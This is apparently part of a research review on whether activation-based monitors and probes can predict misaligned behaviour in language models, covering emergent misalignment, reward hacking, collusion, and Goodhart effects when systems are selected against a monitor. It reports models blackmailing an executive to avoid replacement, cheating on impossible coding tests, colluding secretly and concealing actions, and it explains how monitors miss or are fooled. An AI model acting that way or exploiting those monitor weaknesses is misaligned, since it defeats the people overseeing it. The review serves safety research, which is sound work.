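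A predictor can tell such runs apart from the seven-number profile because the profile records each drift separately. Suppose an axis gives a weight of 0.8 to lost harmlessness and 0.6 to gained power-seeking. A model that loses 0.50 of harmlessness and one that loses 0.14 but gains 0.48 of power-seeking both have a reading of 0.40 on that axis, although their profiles differ.

Harmless training can also cause drift. On LLaMA and Gemma, finetuning on school maths moved the activations in almost the same direction as finetuning on harmful medical advice, though less far. The main test did little to check whether the monitor works when harmless drift is large, because all 12 runs that stayed safe throughout used the number sequences, which moved the models only a little. These runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints.

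Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched control with a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story to replace the reckless one. They finetuned LLaMA and Qwen separately on each version, so the two conditions differed only in the completions. Training on the safety-conscious stories moved LLaMA's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Yet misalignment rates were between 7.4% and 26.4% after training on the reckless stories and below 0.5% after training on the safety-conscious ones.

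The monitor was mostly accurate, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones. At the end of training, its average prediction for LLaMA was 16.3% in the dangerous condition and 3.4% in the harmless one. Qwen had only eight dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor missed four of them. All the misses had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, close enough to the threshold that some of these checkpoints could have been mislabeled.

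Harmless drift caused more false alarms in longer runs. Nghiem and colleagues finetuned the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm that used only the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Small, harmless changes can add up to the same displacement that dangerous training reaches much sooner.

They fixed this by adding the number of training steps and the average displacement per step to the alarm's inputs, and a long harmless run to its calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice. It flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8% for Gemma. In this setting, the seven-number profile did worse than the single axis. It flagged 95% of LLaMA's harmless checkpoints, even though it used the same type of predictor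 and also had the number of steps as an input. Extra measurements give a predictor more ways to fit patterns that hold only in its calibration data.

Even the better alarm had little room for error in its threshold. It fired when the estimated probability of danger passed 50%. At 40% it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed about a quarter of LLaMA's dangerous ones.

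### How much warning drift gives

The trait-space monitor gave almost no advance notice, whereas the warnings of loss explosions came hundreds or thousands of steps ahead. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor fired before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false positives came in runs that later became dangerous, so those alarms were early. But the monitor mostly detects misalignment that is already measurable, so its main advantage is that it takes few resources to run.

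The evidence for early warning is better when only part of the training data is bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large collection. They looked for features that became more active after finetuning on bad advice, then steered the model with them to see which ones affected misalignment.

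The most influential feature, called "toxic persona," is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in finetuned models. The increase in the feature's activation also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones. However, the researchers had used misaligned models from the same experiments to find the feature, so this separation is weaker evidence than it seems.

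They then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

An exploratory experiment with small LLaMA-family models (3 and 8 billion parameters) found a similar gap for activation drift as a whole. It compared models finetuned on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice with a model finetuned only on good advice. At 5% bad data, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did at 100%, and at 10%, 45% as far. Language models that judged the answers found hardly any misalignment below 100% bad data with the original questions, or below 50% with questions optimised to reveal it. The experiment covered one kind of bad data and measured drift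 at one layer. Several models finetuned only on good advice would also be needed to show how much of the 28% was ordinary variation between runs.

Training on a small share of bad data is also different from being at an early stage of training. A model finetuned on 5% bad data may never start giving harmful answers, however long it trains. A raised reading would then correctly indicate bad data but wrongly predict harmful behaviour. However, the behavioural test might be missing something. In the OpenAI study, a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

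Behavioural tests might also do better if they started with the subject of the finetuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject, they found that

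$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions would give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs. At 84% for medicine, the prediction would be 54%.

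The same line fitted different models surprisingly well, but it was less accurate for models left out of the fit, where it explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. It also depended on the training method. Misbehaviour spread less to other subjects when the researchers changed only the last three layers than when they changed only the first three, so developers who changed the method would have to fit a new line. Nghiem and colleagues did not include this kind of behavioural test among their baselines, so when developers know the subject of the training data, it is unclear how much measuring activations adds to asking the model a few questions about that subject.

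### Recalibration after a change of model or training method

Drift tracked danger best when the models started out aligned and were finetuned on about 1,000 examples with supervised LoRA, and when the predictor's training data included dangerous runs of the same model. Nghiem and colleagues tested the effect of changing some of these conditions.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
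|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded prompts for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Finetuning of all weights instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Unseen model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Unseen model, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| The same Qwen model after refitting | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Very few dangerous examples in calibration | 68.0% | 0.0% |
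| Model misaligned from the start | 100.0% | 0.0% |

In several of these cases the monitor still ranked checkpoints well but had the wrong threshold. When all weights were finetuned, for example, its AUROC was 0.93, but its predictions were too low. The drift also reached its full size within about 10 steps instead of about 60. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the true misalignment rates to find that threshold, and a developer who had those rates would have less need for the monitor.

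A monitor may not work on a new model even if it was fitted on data from another model in the same family. The monitor's fitting data included a smaller Qwen, but it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of the larger one. It missed none from Phi-4, even though its fitting data included no models from that family. Refitting it on calibration runs from the larger Qwen reduced the misses to nine, but this requires new finetuning runs with bad data and behavioural tests to label the checkpoints.

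The calibration runs have to include enough dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues removed both harmful advice and extreme sports from the calibration data, the smaller Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, and LLaMA had three. A random forest predicts by averaging rates from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate above 6% if the data contains none. This made the misses for Qwen and Gemma inevitable. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints, and its monitor had a miss rate of only 1.9%.

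A more basic problem arises when the reference version is already misaligned, because the model can then remain dangerous without drifting far. The original monitor never flagged such models at any threshold from 5% to 30%. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint, including safe ones, at thresholds of 5% and 10%. It did better when the researchers counted only rates above 22% as dangerous, but it still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. A system that repeatedly modifies itself could have this problem if each accepted version became the reference for the next. Keeping the first version as the reference avoids that, but harmless drift then accumulates, as it did in the Alpaca runs.

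These tests also didn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. This gap is important because the OpenAI researchers found that rewarding bad advice also produces emergent misalignment. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) studied weights instead of activations, comparing the main direction of weight updates at two points in training. The similarity, where 1 means no change of direction, was around 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. This suggests that some kind of drift accompanies reward hacking, but it doesn't show that activation drift would reveal it.

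Probes trained on a model's activations can become less accurate when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes to recognise things such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after finetuning, but in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

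Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. Developers run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a map between the two sets of activations, so that the old probe works on the new model. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that had degraded enough to need it.

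Updating a model can make a probe's threshold useless even if the probe still ranks cases correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with updated versions. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons. Realigning the activations also preserved AUROC but often left the false positive rate far from its target.

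Resetting the threshold worked better. If developers have stored 1,000 harmless prompts, they can run them through the updated model and choose a threshold that only ten of them exceed. This restored the intended false positive rate without new labels, but developers can't tell from it how many harmful prompts the probe now misses. Resetting the threshold for a monitor of training would also need much more compute, because each harmless example is a finetuning run rather than a prompt.

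All these repairs assume that a direction continues to represent the same trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this by showing that persona vectors from very early in the training of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, could still steer the finished version. But steering only tests whether pushing activations in that direction changes behaviour. A threshold stays valid only if the same reading also continues to indicate the same level of risk.

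*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method couldn't extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related finetuned model could be used instead. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model represents the same trait differently when it adopts a different persona, and that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a result. This matters for emergent misalignment because a model that becomes misaligned may be leaving the assistant persona it had when researchers extracted the directions. The effect can't have been severe in the main trait-space test, because directions from the original models still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones almost every time.

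## Does a reading taken while a model runs predict what it will do?

Drift readings compare one checkpoint with another on a fixed set of prompts. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, can produce thousands of words between the prompt and the answer, so a reading taken on the prompt may not match what the model finally does. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model's internal readings on the prompt moved steadily once 25% of the finetuning data was harmful, but its answers after reasoning didn't change until 90% was. With reasoning switched off, its answers agreed with the internal readings. To find out what a model will do in a particular task, people have to take readings while it works on that task.

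Suppose an agent is tidying a company's server, a note in one folder forbids it to delete the backups, and a probe's reading rises. The reading may describe the prompt, showing only that the agent has read about forbidden deletions. It may describe behaviour already under way, with the agent halfway through writing the delete command. Or it may predict the next action, in which case it would rise before the agent has written anything about deletion, and mainly in runs where deletion follows.

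All three can produce the same AUROC. If every dangerous run in a test contains the note and no safe run does, a probe that detects only the note scores 1.0, and it will also flag every agent that reads the note and obeys it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore set the rule that researchers can credit a probe's AUROC to a variable only if the two groups differ in that variable and in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result.

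A reading that only describes behaviour already under way can still be useful, because it lets people stop a long answer before it ends. But people can usually inspect an agent's full command before it runs, so an internal reading helps there only if it comes earlier than that inspection, takes less compute, or reveals something the text doesn't.

### Reward hacking, token by token

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) a model writes. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They finetuned one version of each on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is graded. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the last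 four layers and fitted a linear classifier for each layer to identify which version had produced a token's activations.

If $p_{t,\ell}$ is the classifier's probability of hacking for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the score for a whole answer is the average over the set of tokens $T$ and the set of layers $L$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}.$$

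With two tokens and two layers, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6, and the monitor flags any score of 0.5 or higher.

The test used further versions, trained on mixtures of the two datasets, that the classifiers had never seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were hacks) and recall (the share of hacks the monitor flagged). It is 1 when both are perfect.

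| Hacking examples in the finetuning data | F1, Falcon | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks. If 80% were, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The training labels are a bigger problem, because the classifiers learned to recognise which version of the model was running. They could have used any difference between the two datasets to do this, including the tone or length of the answers. A monitor that recognised only the version would still give higher scores to models trained on more hacking data, as this one did.

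The timing of the signal differed between models. In Llama the score was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when 5% or 10% of the data was hacking, and was more even at higher shares. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. An early rise comes before the final answer, but these curves are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether an early score can predict which answers will be hacks. The monitor's decision uses the whole reasoning span, so it comes only after the reasoning ends.

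In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), readings from single tokens changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so any one of them was unreliable. A running average of all readings so far is smoother, but each new reading changes it less. If readings lie between 0 and 1, the thousandth can move the average by at most 0.001.

### Predicting whether an answer will be safe

The timing is clearer in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* by Chan, Yong and Bach (2025). They gave reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the model would comply or refuse in its final answer. For their probe, they compressed the activations at the end of a sentence to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them.

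For s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the probe had F1 scores of 69 to 74 out of 100 on three sets of harmful requests. The best text-based method scored 52 to 65. F1 here measures how well a method found the safe answers, which were the minority. In a smaller test with 60 cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

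The probe could also use activations after 20 sentences to predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* supports the idea that models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. Its probes could identify the final answer early enough to cut up to 68% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy.

Every request in the safety test was harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting harm. It could still have learned which kinds of harmful request a model tends to refuse, in which case its predictions would reflect the prompt. Its advantage over a text classifier also varied. The probe had the higher F1 on two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. But on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the text classifier roughly equalled it for one model (53.2 against 52.7) and did better for the other (61.1 against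 54.2).

### Desperation, and what steering adds

Some readings track emotions instead of misbehaviour. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about a character who feels a given emotion, for each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted a direction for each emotion from its activations. To check the directions, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol. The "afraid" reading rose as the dose became life-threatening.

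In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" reading rose while the model was reading other people's desperate emails. It spiked as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the reading rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests.

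So the same number first reflected the prompt and later accompanied the model's reasoning about what to do. An alarm with a low threshold would go off for any inbox containing a panicked email.

A deadline might cause both the rise in the reading and the blackmail that follows it. Steering can rule this out, because researchers change the activations and keep the scenario the same. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. Steering had similar effects on cheating in the programming tasks. Some of the cheating it produced came with composed, methodical text, so someone reading only the text might have missed the change.

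However, steering doesn't show that ordinary readings predict behaviour. The push may be larger than any that occurs naturally, and its effect may not grow steadily with its size. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Anthropic proposes tracking these directions as an early warning. Testing that would require counting how often the readings also spike before harmless behaviour.

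*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* shows that prediction and control can come apart. In a similar scenario, Google's Gemma 3 12B resorted to blackmail in about two thirds of runs on exactly the same prompt, so nothing in the prompt could explain the difference between runs. When the model first noticed its leverage, a probe couldn't reliably tell which way the run would go. By the end of the reasoning, its AUROC was about 0.74. Yet pushing the activations along this decision direction barely changed the blackmail rate, while a push along a "desperate versus calm" direction changed it a lot:

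| Push along the desperate–calm direction | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |

With 15 to 20 runs per condition, chance could easily explain the rise from 67% to 80%, but it is less likely to explain the fall to 13%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the experimenter applied them at different layers and strengths, so it isn't clear that emotion made the difference.

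*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that emotion directions may be stand-ins for situations, such as having few options left. Its evidence comes from the system card (a developer's report on its tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When that model tried to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" reading rose during genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented a wrong proof. In other experiments, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering towards negative emotions made them less common, which doesn't fit a simple rule that negative emotions are dangerous.

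A stand-in might be good enough for a monitor where desperate situations usually lead to misbehaviour, but it could miss a model that calmly hides what it has done. The system card analyses two episodes of concealment with sparse autoencoder features but does not report emotion readings for them. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they were flat while the concealment features were strongly active, an emotion-based monitor would have missed both episodes.

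### Three failed predictions

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three methods before the model had written the harmful text or taken the harmful action. The first was a direction that separated a finetuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original, much as the classifiers in the reward-hacking monitor separated two versions of a model. It separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the reading along it didn't cross the threshold in any of the 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in any of the 342 cases where the researchers wrote the start of an unsafe answer and the model continued it.

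They also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last word of an unsafe opening like this, to predict whether the model would continue in the same way. Probes could identify the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

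Recognising the subject could account for much of an AUROC like that. Suppose half the openings are about hacking and half about drugs, and the model continues 80% of the hacking openings and 40% of the drug ones. A probe that only told the two subjects apart would have an AUROC of about 0.71 for predicting whether the model continues. Such a probe should fail on new subjects. Roughly in line with this, when the researchers trained on one subject and tested on another, they found no benefit in five of the six pairings.

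The last method applied emotion directions to Gemma 3 27B in a blackmail scenario where the model acts through tools. The readings made sense as descriptions of the text. The researchers then compared two versions of the scenario that began identically, and the activations were indistinguishable until the versions diverged, because the same input produces the same activations. So if the fact that leads to blackmail arrives in the next email, no reading taken before that email can predict the blackmail. Steering with emotion directions also looked less special when the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. The experiment on the smaller Gemma model had used only random directions for comparison, which are easier to beat.

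Fomin and colleagues present these negative results as limited, and the results do not rule out prediction in general. The smaller Gemma model's activations did contain some information about its choice, even though the prompt was always the same.

### What the output already reveals

A probe may also pick up something that people could get more easily from the model's output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) examined probes that estimate how badly a model predicts each token. A model's confidence, the probability it gives its most likely next token, is already a good guide to this error. In a small GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the probe's reading and the actual error was 0.514. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael removed the part of both rankings that confidence and the overall size of the activations explained.

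Across 14 models in six families, these controls removed 60.3% of the raw signal on average, and between 43.8% and 75.8% in individual models. The remaining signal varied a lot, surviving in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters but mostly disappearing in those with 3 and 8 billion.

The 60.3% applies to errors in predicting text, and the spurious share of a deception probe's signal may differ. But the same confound could affect such a probe. If a model tends to be unsure of its next words when it is about to cheat, a probe that detects uncertainty will appear to detect cheating.

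### Instructed to collude, or choosing to

Earlier studies had found that probes could detect secret collusion between AI agents almost perfectly, but those studies had given an instruction to collude to every colluder and to no honest agent. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. Their main experiments used groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, which discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted.

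A probe built with the published method couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A stronger probe, trained with refusers among its negative examples, separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that they had declined, and the probe could have been detecting that note. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With another task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have occurred because the inputs were unlike the probe's training data.

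To study the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same invitation to collude and told them that the choice was theirs. By their criteria, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. Because all the agents had the same instruction, a probe trained on their choices couldn't use it to tell them apart. The probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in scenarios not used in training. This figure probably overstates how well the probe predicts, because an agent could agree to collude in a private message before the reading was taken, and the probe may have detected that agreement. In the original test of colluders against refusers, with instructions and private messages removed, the new probe scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier one.

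The activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision, but not enough for a reliable alarm. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest groups, the probe detected only 45% of attempts to collude.

### The same action, allowed and forbidden

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, compared internal readings with text at several points in an agent's work. They wrote pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy, so that an action was allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters did the tasks with simulated tools. A probe took the internal readings, and a text classifier and a language-model monitor received the same information as the probe, up to the same moment.

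| When the researchers took the reading | Probe AUROC | Text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent read the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before it wrote the command, all comparisons | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| The same moment, compared with the allowed version of the action | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The early reading, taken two actions before the violation while the agent was still working out its plan, is the better test of prediction. Its score of 0.580 is only a little better than chance, and the text classifier did slightly better than the probe. By the later reading, the agent had finished reasoning about its next step, so its plan was often in the text, and a text monitor did about as well as the probe.

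Internal readings were more useful when the agents' text revealed less. The researchers also tried to predict whether an agent would give a false report after breaking a rule. When they told agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language-model monitor. A text classifier trained for the task reached 0.78, so most of the information was still available in the text to a monitor trained to find it.

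### Asking the model for a number

People without access to a model's activations can ask it to rate its own state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9 and compared the answer with a probe's reading of the same state.

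The probe readings matched the ratings poorly. Readings taken before the question had a significant positive association with the ratings in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Even in those 13, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, a correlation of about 0.14. During the conversations, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings rose.

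Ratings matched the probe better when the researchers read it after asking the question. The association was then significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in them. But the question changed the activations and moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. A rating therefore mostly reflects the model's state after someone has asked about it.

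The probes aren't a perfect standard either, but they passed two checks. Steering along them changed the models' replies in the expected way, and their readings changed when the researchers told a model to sound, for example, as happy as possible. Steering also changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But they aren't specific, because a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the probe for some other state in only 9 combinations. Larger models did no better. The study didn't compare ratings with later actions, so it gives no reason to use a model's self-rating to predict misbehaviour.

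### Controls for a predictive claim

Anyone who claims that a reading predicts an action should be able to show that it passes these tests:

- Take the reading before the action and its outcome appear anywhere in the input. In the collusion experiments, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, and nothing to work with before it.
- Compare runs that had the same prompt but ended differently. Where that isn't possible, include agents that had the same instruction or opportunity and held back.
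- Test the probe on subjects, scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five ways and scored each discussion with a probe that had seen neither its wording nor its scenario.
- Calculate AUROC within each type of task. Otherwise a probe can do well by recognising the tasks in which violations are common. Fayyazi and colleagues did this, and also refitted their probes on shuffled labels to see what score chance would produce.
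- Give simpler methods the same information up to the same moment. These should include a trained text classifier, the model's output confidence and trivial features. Message length, message count, speaking position and group size were enough to separate colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883.
- If the claim is also that the direction causes the behaviour, steer with unrelated learned directions as well as random ones, and read the outputs. When the experimenter removed the decision direction from all 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B, blackmail fell to zero, but only because the model was writing gibberish.

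## What happens when a system is trained or selected to keep the number low?

All of those controls test a reading on models that have not been trained to lower it. Training a model to lower the reading makes the reading a target, and according to the usual wording of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Selection can have a similar effect, for example when a developer tries several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best number.

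### Selecting on a noisy reading

Suppose that a reading $R$ is the sum of a system's true danger $D$ and an error $E$. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a negative $D$ means that a version is safer than average. Someone picks a version with a reading of $-2$. Since $D$ and $E$ have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be responsible for the low reading, and on average each contributes half of it. The expected danger is therefore only $-1$. In general,

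$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid R = r] = r \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(D) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

If the error had three times the variance of the danger, the expected danger at the same reading would be $-0.5$.

The lowest reading among only eight random versions averages about $-2$. A version with that reading still has about an 8% chance of being more dangerous than average. Selection does reduce the danger on average, and stricter selection reduces it more. The lowest of 1,000 versions would have an average reading of $-4.6$ and an average danger of $-2.3$.

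Selection can stop helping if the error is occasionally very large. Suppose one version in a thousand breaks the monitor, which gives it an error of $-10$ whatever its danger. If a gate accepts readings of $-2$ or below, only about 1% of the versions it accepts have a broken monitor, and their average danger is $-1.3$. If the gate accepts only readings of $-8$ or below, almost every version it accepts has a broken monitor, and their average danger is about $-0.06$, so nearly all of the benefit is lost.

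*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for rewards, which developers want to be high. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected true value of whatever passes the threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold gets stricter. (The proof also needs a mild regularity condition on the error.) If the error's tail is light enough, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

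The difference comes from the most likely way to reach an extreme total. When danger and error are both normal, a total of $-8$ is far more likely to come from both being near $-4$ than from one being near $-8$, so each contributes about half. Now suppose danger is still normal, but the chance of an error below $-x$ is $1/x^2$. The chance of an error below $-8$ is then 1 in 64, while the chance of a danger below $-4$ is about 1 in 32,000, so almost every reading of $-8$ will come from error alone.

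Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them, to find out which case applies in practice. The scores looked light-tailed on text from a language model, but one reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none that would raise the average score much for a small penalty. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search couldn't cover all possible inputs, and the study didn't measure monitors that read activations.

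The assumption that error is independent of danger is harder to defend. Suppose that a monitor is perfectly accurate for versions with a danger below $-1$ or above 1, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of danger. But the lowest readings come almost entirely from the versions in between, because their errors spread more widely than danger does. None of those versions has a danger below $-1$, so the average danger levels off near $-1$ however strict the selection gets. With independent normal error, the average would keep falling. A probe that has learned a confound, such as the subject of a prompt, would also have errors that depend on what the model is doing.

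### Overoptimisation curves

In all of those examples, stricter selection may stop helping, but the versions it picks are never more dangerous on average than versions chosen at random. Experiments with reward models show that real optimisation can do more damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure true quality at every stage of optimisation. This would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

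They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward that trains the language model. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

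where $Q(x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $P(x)$ is the new model's. If the starting model chose between two answers equally often and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. For best-of-$n$ there is a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

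$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$, the answers are no better than those of the starting model, although the proxy's own score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so optimisation against them could go further before quality fell.

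The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Independent normal error can't produce a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even when they are far too long. A safety monitor has the same weakness if training moves the system into states its calibration didn't cover.

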